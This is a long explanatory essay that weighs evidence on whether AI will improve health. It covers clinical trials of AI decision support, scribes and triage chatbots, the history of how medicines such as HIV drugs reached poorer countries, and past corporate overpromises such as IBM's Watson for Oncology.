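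The trial would also have missed some slower benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, one of the clinical officers, heard an unusual whoosh in an infant's chest, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says she would otherwise have sent the child home. Nobody can tell from one story how often this happens, but a missed heart defect might well cause no treatment failure within two weeks.

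Experts rated about 4% of the red alerts they reviewed as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Reviewers linked no serious harm to the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Clinicians who rely on AI may also lose some of their skill. In Penda's earlier study they seemed to gain skill instead, as the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% while clinicians learned to avoid them. But *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) found that after clinics in Poland introduced AI, doctors working without it detected fewer growths than before. The study compared two periods and wasn't randomised, so something other than AI may explain the drop.

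### Software that writes the doctor's notes

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the doctor to correct. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. After two months, one scribe, Nabla, had cut the time spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to the comparison group. The other, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, made no significant difference. The doctors used the scribes in about a third of visits, so regular users may have saved more.

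The time saved per note was small. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, doctors using Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds, but those without a scribe also cut theirs by 18 seconds. Subtracting the comparison group's improvement leaves 23 seconds, or less than eight minutes over a day with 20 patients.

More dramatic claims about burnout have the same problem. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout among clinicians at six US health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe. The study had no comparison group without scribes, so nobody knows how much burnout would have fallen anyway.

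Randomised trials suggest that AI scribes make doctors' work less tiring. At the University of Wisconsin, researchers randomly assigned 66 practitioners to start using a scribe at one of three times. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that a combined score for exhaustion and detachment fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. The practitioners also spent about 22 minutes less a day on notes, but they didn't find their work meaningfully more fulfilling. Everyone knew whether they had a scribe, and people who have just received a helpful new tool may describe their mood more favourably. The health system later expanded from 66 licences to more than 600, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026).

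Patients might benefit if doctors used the time saved by AI scribes to see more of them. In a larger study that wasn't randomised, more than 1,800 clinicians with scribes spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation than colleagues without them, and saw one extra patient every two weeks. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that they did just as much work on records outside working hours.

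None of these studies measured patients' health. The UCLA doctors said the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant mistakes, mostly omissions or wrong pronouns, and reported one mild safety incident. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review of 13 scribe studies and other research, rated the evidence on time savings as low-certainty.

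### Why people did worse than the chatbots they used

Penda's clinicians had the training to recognise a bad suggestion, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache at home usually doesn't. To test how well people manage at home, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios in late 2024 and asked them to imagine being the patient, as reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice. Some used one of three AI models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

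When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time but chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, significantly worse than the comparison group, who didn't use them. They chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the comparison group.

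The researchers searched the conversations to see where the information was lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The problems began with the opening message, which left out details the model needed in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The person supplied more later in only seven of those 16. People then often failed to pick out the correct suggestion. The models mentioned about two conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and participants' choices were hardly more accurate than if they had accepted every suggestion.

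Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces exchanges in which two participants described the same dangerous bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. The model told one of them to rest in a dark room and take a painkiller. The other wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and the model told that person to go to the emergency room. A doctor would have asked how quickly the pain began. As *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out, a model doesn't have to do this work on an exam question, because the clinician who wrote the question has already collected the relevant facts.

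Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with an AI model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results did not reliably predict which scenarios people would find difficult. Companies that test a chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss important failures that occur with real users.

One limit of the experiment is that the participants weren't ill. Someone in pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to think clearly. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones have more medical knowledge, but the 2024 models could already give the right answer most of the time, so better knowledge alone would not solve the problem, though better questions and clearer advice from the models might. A registered trial listed on Syfrah is designed to compare people who use DeepSeek, a newer family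 of models, with people who use a search engine.

### Tests of newer chatbots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than was needed. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

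The 52% depends on very few cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that only four of the 60 cases were clear emergencies, so the figure comes from 16 versions of each. The test also made the chatbot choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. When the researchers ran the basic versions of those four cases on six other recent models, the models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time. When they rewrote the cases as ordinary messages and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. But all of those underestimates recommended same-day care, which the scoring counted as less than an emergency, and many told the patient what to check before deciding whether to go to hospital.

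In another experiment, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in all 25 of its free answers and in none of the 25 where it had to pick a letter. So the 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses its users' emergencies. The replication doesn't show that the chatbot is safe either, since no patients took part and ChatGPT Health wasn't tested.

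Chatbots can also be too cautious. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in one version of its test GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies but chose the right level of care for only 23 of 84 less urgent cases. A model could get a perfect score on emergencies by sending everyone to hospital, but that would fill emergency rooms with people who don't need them.

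A trial with real patients in China had more encouraging results. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 hospital patients to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist. Among patients who used it without help from staff, the average consultation took 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4, and patients found it easier to communicate with the doctor. The trial measured the consultation and people's opinions of it, but not patients' health. The shorter consultations saved time for doctors but not for patients, who first spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot.

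This chatbot used a small, inexpensive model, but its design avoided two of the problems that Bean and colleagues found. The chatbot asked patients about their symptoms, so they didn't have to know which ones to mention, and a specialist read the report, so they didn't have to choose between possible diagnoses. Designing a chatbot around what patients can do may matter more than using a better model.

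### Exam scores, official clearance and popularity

A good exam score shows that a model can answer similar questions. Bean and colleagues selected questions about the conditions in their scenarios from a standard medical test. In several cases a model scored above 80% on these questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding scenario right.

Suppose an AI gives a correct warning 95% of the time, clinicians act on half of its correct warnings, and acting on a warning improves the outcome for one patient in 50. About one in 100 patients who should get a warning would then benefit. Raising the AI's accuracy to 100% would barely increase that share, but persuading clinicians to act on every correct warning would double it. An exam measures only the first of these three numbers, while a trial that follows patients' health measures their combined effect.

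Clearance by a regulator is better evidence than an exam score, because the company has to show what its product does and answer for its safety. By 2025 the FDA had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI, 723 of them for radiology, according to a count that 凤凰网 cites. But a company can usually get such a device cleared by showing that it is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. That often means testing it on stored images with known diagnoses, without following any patients. Such a test can show that a program spots tumours accurately, but doctors may not use it well. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, although the AI alone outperformed them.

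Popularity is even weaker evidence. Nearly one in five of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot concerned someone's own symptoms or condition, according to a study cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026). *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* reports that one in ten Australians had asked ChatGPT about health by early 2025. People clearly want free advice at any hour, but they can't easily tell whether it is good. Most headaches go away, so most people who ask a chatbot about a headache will feel better afterwards whatever it told them. But with so many users, even a small average benefit or harm would affect many people, which is a good reason to run larger trials.

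### Tutoring and business advice

Altman's blog post offered a personal tutor for every student as the alternative to curing cancer, and researchers have tested simpler versions of that idea. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the version that gave hints raised them by 127%.

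The students then took an exam without any help. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books, probably because they had copied answers instead of learning. Those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the students with books. Measuring only the practice problems would have made both chatbots look very successful.

AI has done better when it helps a human tutor. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 900 tutors to work with or without an AI that suggested what to say next. The tutors taught mathematics online to 1,800 American schoolchildren. Children whose tutors had the AI were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and nine points more likely if their tutor had earlier received low ratings. The AI cost about $20 a year per tutor. The study measured the gain with short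 tests during the tutoring, so the gain may not last, but the children had to pass those tests themselves.

Advice about money and work could matter even more to people on low incomes. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave a random selection of small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, it had no detectable effect on their sales and profits. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Struggling owners may have asked about harder problems, or had less experience in recognising bad advice.

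## Records of access: who gets new medicines and AI tools

Averages can hide who gains from new medicines, as they did among the Kenyan business owners. Amodei is not very worried about this because he thinks medicines, unlike many other technologies, generally get used.

He is more careful about poor countries. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving. He suggests that by then the developing world should be substantially healthier than rich countries are today. He cites as precedents the campaigns that wiped out smallpox and nearly wiped out polio. AI could help plan such campaigns better, and some inventions would make them simpler, such as a malaria vaccine that needs only one dose. He says success would take a huge effort from governments, charities and AI companies.

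Amodei is less sure that AI can make poor countries rich, because corruption and weak institutions are hard to fix with intelligence. He also worries that some people will refuse treatments that would help them, though he expects most to change their minds. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year, twice the rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 a person, it would take the full ten years, since income would reach only about $5,000 after five.

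### HIV drugs

Doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with combinations of three drugs in 1996, which turned a usually fatal infection into one that people could live with for decades. The drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year. At the end of 2003, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them, around 2% of those who needed treatment. AIDS killed more than ten million people worldwide between 1996 and 2004, most of them in Africa.

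The drugs were not expensive to make. The Advocate (2001) reported that in February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a year's supply of one combination to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for $350, and to governments for $600. The same supply cost $10,400 in the United States. Cipla could offer these prices because India then granted patents only on ways of making medicines, not on the medicines themselves.

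A cheap offer was not enough to get the drugs into clinics. Poorer countries were still paying about $1,200 per person a year in 2003, according to *Big drops in the cost of antiretroviral medicines* (2021) by UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV. By 2018 most of the common combinations cost less than $100 a year in sub-Saharan Africa. UNAIDS credits the fall to activists and to competition between makers of generics, or copies of brand-name drugs. MSF adds that countries used exceptions in patent law to allow generics. Even $100 a year is too much for a family living on a few dollars a day, so most of the money came from governments and two large aid programmes, the Global Fund (begun in 2002) and America's PEPFAR (begun in 2003).

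By the end of 2011, 15 years after the treatment arrived, 54% of eligible people in poorer countries were receiving it. This was one of the greatest successes in global health, yet Amodei hopes to reach the halfway mark in five to ten years, a period that also has to include inventing the medicines.

The benefit was still large. By 2025 about 78% of people with HIV were on treatment, as Frontline AIDS's *UNAIDS report raises urgent questions* notes, and annual deaths had fallen from a peak of about two million to 570,000. But UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) reports that almost half of children with HIV were still untreated.

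Access can also shrink. Foreign funding for HIV programmes fell 18% in 2025, to $7.3 billion, the lowest level in nearly two decades. The Financial Express reports that some countries spent more of their own money, which kept the fall in total funding to 6%. UNAIDS (2026) found that these countries mostly protected treatment, but the number of people who received preventive HIV drugs at least once during the year fell by 38%.

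These cuts came just as a far better preventive drug appeared. Lenacapavir, injected twice a year, prevented 96% to 100% of infections in trials. It costs about $28,000 a year in the United States, but its maker, Gilead, has licensed generic companies to supply 120 countries, and two of those companies will charge $40 a year from 2027. The short course of tablets needed at the start costs up to $17 more, according to Unitaid, an agency that helps bring new health products to poorer countries. Generics should arrive within three years of the trial results being published, compared with the usual six or more, according to the Access to Medicine Foundation's *Edging closer to lenacapavir access in low- and middle-income countries* (2025).

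Lenacapavir shows that access can come much faster when companies, charities and buyers plan for it early, but its licence excludes some countries, including Brazil, where some of the trial volunteers lived. MSF says about a quarter of new HIV infections occur in the excluded countries. The United States and the Global Fund (2026) aim to reach three million people by the end of 2028, using Gilead's supply until generics arrive. In May 2026, the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *Lenacapavir and Long-Acting HIV PrEP* (2026) counted about 5,700 people reached in Kenya and 3,200 in Eswatini, with smaller numbers elsewhere.

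### COVID-19 vaccines

The price of COVID-19 vaccines mattered much less, because AstraZeneca sold its vaccine at cost during the pandemic, for a few dollars a dose. In 2021 the problem was supply. Rich countries had bought most of the early doses in advance. COVAX, the international scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India stopped exports for much of the year when its own epidemic worsened. COVAX had aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion. By then most people in rich countries had been vaccinated, while fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

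*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates, using a model of the epidemic, that vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year. If every country had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people, vaccines would have prevented an estimated 45% more deaths in low-income countries.

Covid-19 vaccine doses were plentiful in 2022, but only about a third of people in low-income countries ever received one. Some doses arrived close to their expiry dates, clinics lacked refrigerators and staff, and many people no longer saw much reason to be vaccinated. These vaccines, Amodei's example of fast approval, also show that delivering a medicine can take longer than approving it.

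### Weight-loss and diabetes drugs

American regulators approved semaglutide for diabetes in December 2017, as Ozempic, and for weight loss in 2021, as Wegovy. Wegovy's list price was about $1,350 a month. Barber, Gotham and colleagues (2024) estimated in *JAMA Network Open* that a generic manufacturer could profitably sell a month's supply of Ozempic for less than $5.

India has about 90 million adults with diabetes, but Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that developed semaglutide, didn't sell injections of the drug there until 2025. The Indian patent on the drug expired in March 2026. Within a day, at least six companies had launched copies at 1,300 to 4,200 rupees a month, according to ThePrint's *Dr Reddy's, Sun Pharma, Glenmark kick off generic semaglutide price war*. The cheapest, at about $14, cost roughly an eighth as much as Novo's Wegovy did in India, based on prices in Bloomberg's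 *Ozempic Copies at $14 in India as Novo Patent Expires* (2026). Novo had cut its own prices by up to 37% in anticipation. Business Today (2026) forecast that more than 40 manufacturers would enter the market during the year.

This fall in price is good evidence that markets bring costs down, but it came more than eight years after the first approval, and $14 buys only a starting dose in a vial. That monthly price is around a twentieth of the average Indian income, and most patients would have to pay it themselves for as long as they took the drug. In the United States, the main patent lasts until about 2032.

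### Gene therapy for sickle cell disease

Casgevy comes closer to a cure than any of these drugs. Doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells, a laboratory edits them with CRISPR, and the patient has strong chemotherapy to make room for the edited cells before getting them back. In the main trial, 29 of 31 sickle cell patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. American regulators approved the treatment in December 2023, and its list price was $2.2 million.

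Vertex, which makes the sickle cell treatment Casgevy, says about 40 people had received it between its launch and the end of September 2025, some of them for a related blood disease. Nearly eight million people have sickle cell disease, and more than three-quarters of the babies born with it are in sub-Saharan Africa. Besides the price, few people have been treated because collecting enough cells can take several attempts, the patient spends weeks in hospital, and the chemotherapy can cause infertility. The US government has negotiated a deal that ties what state health programmes pay to whether the treatment works, and 33 states have joined. Public purchasing may therefore help Americans on low incomes, but it won't create transplant wards in rural Nigeria.

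Amodei's general claim looks doubtful even when a medicine doesn't cost $2.2 million. Hydroxyurea is a cheap pill that American regulators approved for sickle cell disease in 1998. It reduces pain crises, and a trial in four African countries found it safe and effective for children there. Most African children with the disease still don't get it, partly because many never have the blood test that would diagnose them.

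### Why some medicines spread faster

The waits in this table run from the first approval or widespread use to the first low-cost supply.

| Medicine | First available | Low-cost supply | Wait | Main obstacles in poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV combinations | 1996 | 2001 | 5 years | Patents, then money and clinics |
| Semaglutide | 2017 | 2026, in India | 8 years | Patents |
| COVID-19 vaccines | 2020 | 2021 | Under a year | Supply, then delivery |
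| Casgevy | 2023 | None | – | Manufacturing and hospital care |
| Lenacapavir, for prevention | 2025 | 2027 (planned) | 2 years | Aid money, and patents where the licence doesn't apply |

AI could help with some of these obstacles, for example by predicting where clinics will run out of a drug, but it has much less effect on patents. A patent usually lasts 20 years from the date a company applies, which is normally before human trials begin. If AI shortened the trials from ten years to seven, people who could afford the branded medicine would get it three years earlier. In a country like India, which doesn't extend patents to make up for time spent on trials, generic companies would still have to wait for the same expiry date. Patients who depend on generics would therefore gain from faster trials only if the company granted a licence, though they would still gain if AI discovered the drug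 sooner.

Access also depends on the type of medicine. A factory can make pills for millions of people, so competition can push the price close to the cost of the ingredients. Casgevy and the cancer vaccine intismeran each require a separate batch for every patient. Automation may make such treatments cheaper, but there is no good reason to expect their prices to fall by 99%, as those of HIV drugs did. If scientists could edit blood cells with a single injection instead, the treatment would be far easier to provide widely. Amodei is right that some inventions solve delivery problems, so researchers can do a lot to widen access by choosing what to invent.

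### How revenue steers research

People can get a medicine only if somebody develops it, and companies develop medicines that they expect to sell. Pedrique, Strub-Wourgaft and colleagues (2013) found that only four of the 336 entirely new drugs that regulators approved between 2000 and 2011 were for neglected diseases, the infections that mainly affect poor people in tropical countries. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, estimated that each additional new drug requires about $2.5 billion of extra expected revenue.

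Private investment in AI drug discovery has followed the same pattern. About 70% of it over five years went to cancer, brain diseases and COVID-19, according to *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2023 report that the research charity Wellcome commissioned from BCG. Almost all of the money went to companies in rich countries and China. In a survey for the report, 42% of researchers in rich countries said they regularly used AI methods, compared with 19% in poorer ones.

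Wellcome argues that cheaper discovery could make it worthwhile to develop medicines for many more diseases. That is possible, but trials account for most of the cost. Suppose a drug for a tropical disease costs $30 million to discover and $300 million to test, including failures, and its buyers can pay $100 million in total. The company would lose $230 million. If AI made discovery free, it would still lose $200 million. If AI also doubled the success rate and so halved the cost of testing, the loss would fall to $50 million.

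Even then, no company would take on the project, but a foundation with $230 million could pay for four such drugs instead of one. AI could therefore help a lot with neglected diseases even if treating them stays unprofitable. If companies follow profit alone, they will probably use cheaper discovery first for rare diseases in rich countries, where a few patients can bring in a lot of revenue.

Donors can also increase the revenue from medicines for poor countries. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumonia vaccines for these countries, which gave manufacturers a reason to build the capacity to make them. A similar commitment for a tuberculosis drug would reward any company that developed one, whether or not it used AI.

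Researchers have begun to use AI on neglected diseases. Turon, Hlozek and colleagues (2023) trained 15 models for malaria and tuberculosis research at H3D, a drug discovery centre in Cape Town that had no previous experience with machine learning. They used a decade of the centre's results. The models need little computing power and predict, for example, whether a compound will dissolve, harm the heart or break down in the liver, which helps chemists decide which compounds to make. Companies have also opened some of their tools to outside scientists. Wellcome mentions Moderna's programme for infectious diseases and AtomNet, a system that predicts which molecules will bind to a target.

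None of this work has yet produced an approved medicine, but it shows that the methods can work cheaply outside rich countries, given good data. Many neglected diseases lack such data because companies had no reason to collect them.

### Who uses AI tools

Software should be much easier to spread than medicine because an extra copy costs almost nothing. The World Bank is optimistic for this reason in *World Development Report 2026*, its first full assessment of AI in poorer countries. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

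That comparison is too favorable, because middle-income countries have about three-quarters of the world's people. Their share of ChatGPT's traffic was also lower by April 2025, at a little over 40%, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. In *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, Liu, Huang and Wang (2025) used website traffic to estimate use in that month.

| Countries | Internet users who used ChatGPT | Monthly visits to the 60 leading AI tools per internet user |
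|---|---|---|
| High income | 24% | 1.9 |
| Upper-middle income | 5.8% | 0.5 |
| Lower-middle income | 4.7% | 0.4 |
| Low income | 0.7% | 0.08 |

Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, so the last row means that roughly one person in 500 there used ChatGPT. The figures exclude people who use AI inside other programs, and they are less reliable for China. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

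The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries appears to be widening in percentage points but holding steady in relative terms. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. The difference rose from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1, which Microsoft calls a widening divide. But use grew by nearly a fifth in both groups, so the South's rate stayed a little over half the North's.

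Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that people use AI less in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little text for models to learn from, even after adjusting for income and internet access. The mostly rich countries of the OECD have gaps too. *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026) reports that large firms there are more than twice as likely as the average firm to use AI, and that there is a nearly fivefold gap in use between young people and older people, who most often need a doctor.

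These figures may leave out the tools that are most useful to poor countries. In Ghana, Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones, gave pupils nearly a year's worth of extra learning for as little as $5 each, according to the World Bank. In Bangladesh, AI that reads images of the eye let clinics screen 40% more diabetic patients a day for damage that can lead to blindness, though screening more people helps only if those who need treatment get it. Neither tool needed a local data centre or an expensive model.

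### Tools that work worse for some people

Access to an AI tool isn't enough if its developers built it for patients elsewhere. The World Bank reports that a medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. Patients who pay for unnecessary tests may have less money left for medicine, so the tool could leave them worse off than if they had no AI.

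Bias can also come from what a program predicts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software gave them lower scores. Black patients made up 17.7% of those it automatically selected for extra help. Selecting patients by illness would have raised that share to 46.5%. Changing what the software predicted removed most of the bias.

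Skin disease is a harder case because developers train AI mostly on photographs of light skin. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested three programs that look for skin cancer. They measured how often each program scored a cancerous growth higher than a harmless one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Program | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 64% | 55% |
| DeepDerm | 61% | 50% |
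| HAM10000 | 72% | 57% |

DeepDerm did no better than chance on images of dark skin. Further training on more varied images closed the performance gap between light and dark skin for the programs the researchers could retrain, which suggests that the main problem was the training data.

A tool can also help everyone and still make inequality worse. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which more than 800 doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, with and without suggestions from an AI. The AI was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, and it raised the doctors' accuracy by more than a third. General practitioners improved on both but more on light skin, which widened the gap in their accuracy between skin tones by about five percentage points.

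### Unequal benefit and no benefit

People who expect the gains to stay with the rich have the stronger case for the first decade. Their evidence includes the years it took HIV drugs to reach poor countries, the unequal supply of COVID-19 vaccines in their first year, the price of semaglutide before its patent expired and the small number of people who have received Casgevy. The case for falling costs is stronger over 20 or 30 years, at least for pills, vaccines and software. Tens of millions of people are alive because HIV drugs eventually reached them, although the drugs arrived shamefully late.

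Amodei's claim that medicines generally get used is therefore roughly true in the long run, but his guess that half the benefits will arrive in five to ten years is optimistic. That pace is plausible for a cheap drug with an early licence and a large public buyer, as lenacapavir may soon show, but very unlikely for a treatment that needs a transplant ward. Cuts in aid make it harder to achieve. Foreign funding for development of all kinds fell by 23% in 2025, according to UNAIDS, and discoveries in biology can't make up for a lack of money to buy the medicines.

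It would be perverse to hold back a cancer drug because Americans would get it first, since the drug would still help some people. But if a new treatment could save a million lives a year in poor countries and reached them ten years late, up to ten million people would die waiting. Some people may also lose more than they gain, because a drug that reaches their country in 2040 won't make up for a job they lose to AI this year. The World Bank warns that AI could take over call-centre work, which has been a route into the middle class in many developing countries.

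## The record of companies: promises, money and public trust

Slow and unequal access is one reason to distrust the promise that AI will cure disease. Another is that the people making the promise stand to make a lot of money from AI. Critics who call the promise marketing may mean that executives don't believe it, that they believe it but exaggerate, or that they use it to raise money and resist regulation.

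No private email or similar evidence has come to light to prove that Amodei, Hassabis or Altman doesn't believe his own promises. Hassabis founded Isomorphic in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Amodei trained as a biophysicist, and he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that his father had died of an illness that became largely curable a few years later. These facts suggest that both men mean what they say. Altman has written too little about how AI would cure cancer to show whether he does too.

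Exaggeration is easier to check, because some earlier promises have had time to come true or fail. Companies make the promise in documents they write for investors, so its use in raising money is on record.

A profit motive makes a forecast less informative, but it doesn't make it false. In early 2020 Moderna had never brought a product to market, and its executives stood to make fortunes if people believed in mRNA vaccines, but the vaccine worked. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will largely cure cancer within a decade. Suppose also that an AI executive would promise a cure 90% of the time if one were coming, and 80% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the promise should raise the listener's estimate only to about 11%. If an expert with nothing to sell would also promise a cure 90% of the time if one were coming, but only 10% of the time if it weren't, the same promise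 from the expert should raise the estimate to 50%.

### IBM's Watson for Oncology

IBM's computer system Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The next year IBM began working with cancer hospitals, including Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, on a version that would recommend treatments. A sales representative said it could even suggest new approaches to cancer care.

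In 2017 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT interviewed dozens of doctors, IBM executives and AI experts, and found that IBM's Watson system created no new knowledge. A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had taught it what to recommend, sometimes on thin evidence. IBM had published no papers showing that it worked as advertised. Science-Based Medicine, a blog that examines medical claims, collected the results that hospitals had presented at a conference that year on how often Watson agreed with local doctors.

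| Hospital's location | Cancer | Agreement with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Bangalore, India | Lung | 96% |
| Bangalore, India | Rectal | 93% |
| Bangalore, India | Colon | 81% |
| Bangkok, Thailand | Several types | 83% |
| Incheon, South Korea | High-risk colon | 73% |
| Incheon, South Korea | Stomach | 43% |

At a hospital in Copenhagen, doctors agreed with Watson only about a third of the time and dropped the project. They complained that Watson relied too heavily on American studies. South Korean researchers found that the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer wasn't covered by the national insurance system.

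Even 100% agreement with doctors couldn't have supported IBM's larger claim, because a system that always agrees with them offers no new approaches. When the system disagrees, researchers have to follow the patients to find out which recommendation was right, and these studies didn't do that.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas also began its own Watson project in 2012. University auditors found that the hospital had mishandled about $62 million and bypassed its own technology staff. IBM stopped supporting the project in September 2016. The audit was about the hospital's management, so it provides little evidence on whether the software could have worked.

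In 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations made in tests on invented patients. At least some people at IBM therefore knew about serious faults while the company was still promoting the product. Critics of today's executives lack this kind of evidence. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies, and in 2022 it sold most of the business to an investment firm.

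Watson was much weaker than today's models, so its failure is poor evidence about what they can do. But IBM's basic mistake was selling the product before anyone had tested whether patients did better with it, and a company could make the same mistake with a far more capable model.

Like IBM, Microsoft promised too much. According to Science-Based Medicine, the company said in 2016 that it would "solve" cancer within a decade by treating it like a computer virus that corrupts the body's cells. That decade ended in 2026, and Transformer reports that cancer still kills more than 188,000 people a week.

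### Calico and Isomorphic Labs

Google founded Calico in 2013 to study ageing, and *Time* magazine asked on its cover whether Google could solve death. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, told the magazine that ideas in health care can take 10 or 20 years to become real. Calico partnered with the drug company AbbVie in 2014, and by 2021 the two had agreed to put in up to $3.5 billion. Calico still has no medicine on the market, and its drug for ALS failed in a trial in January 2025.

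Calico has several years left on Page's schedule. Its record so far shows that a rich technology company can hire excellent scientists and still find ageing research slow. It is limited evidence about AI, because Calico began as a biology laboratory rather than an AI company.

Isomorphic Labs is a better test because its whole business is designing drugs with AI. In January 2025, Hassabis said he hoped to have its first drugs in human trials by the end of that year. In January 2026, with no trial under way, he moved the date to the end of 2026. The delay did not seem to deter investors. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May and another $5 billion in November (Taylor, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*).

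When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced the November round, it had already missed its first date and had six weeks left to meet the second. Hassabis said the money would help drive the first programmes "towards clinical trials". The company reported good results in earlier tests of its drugs for cancer and immune diseases, but it didn't publish the data, name the first drug or say when a volunteer would take it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

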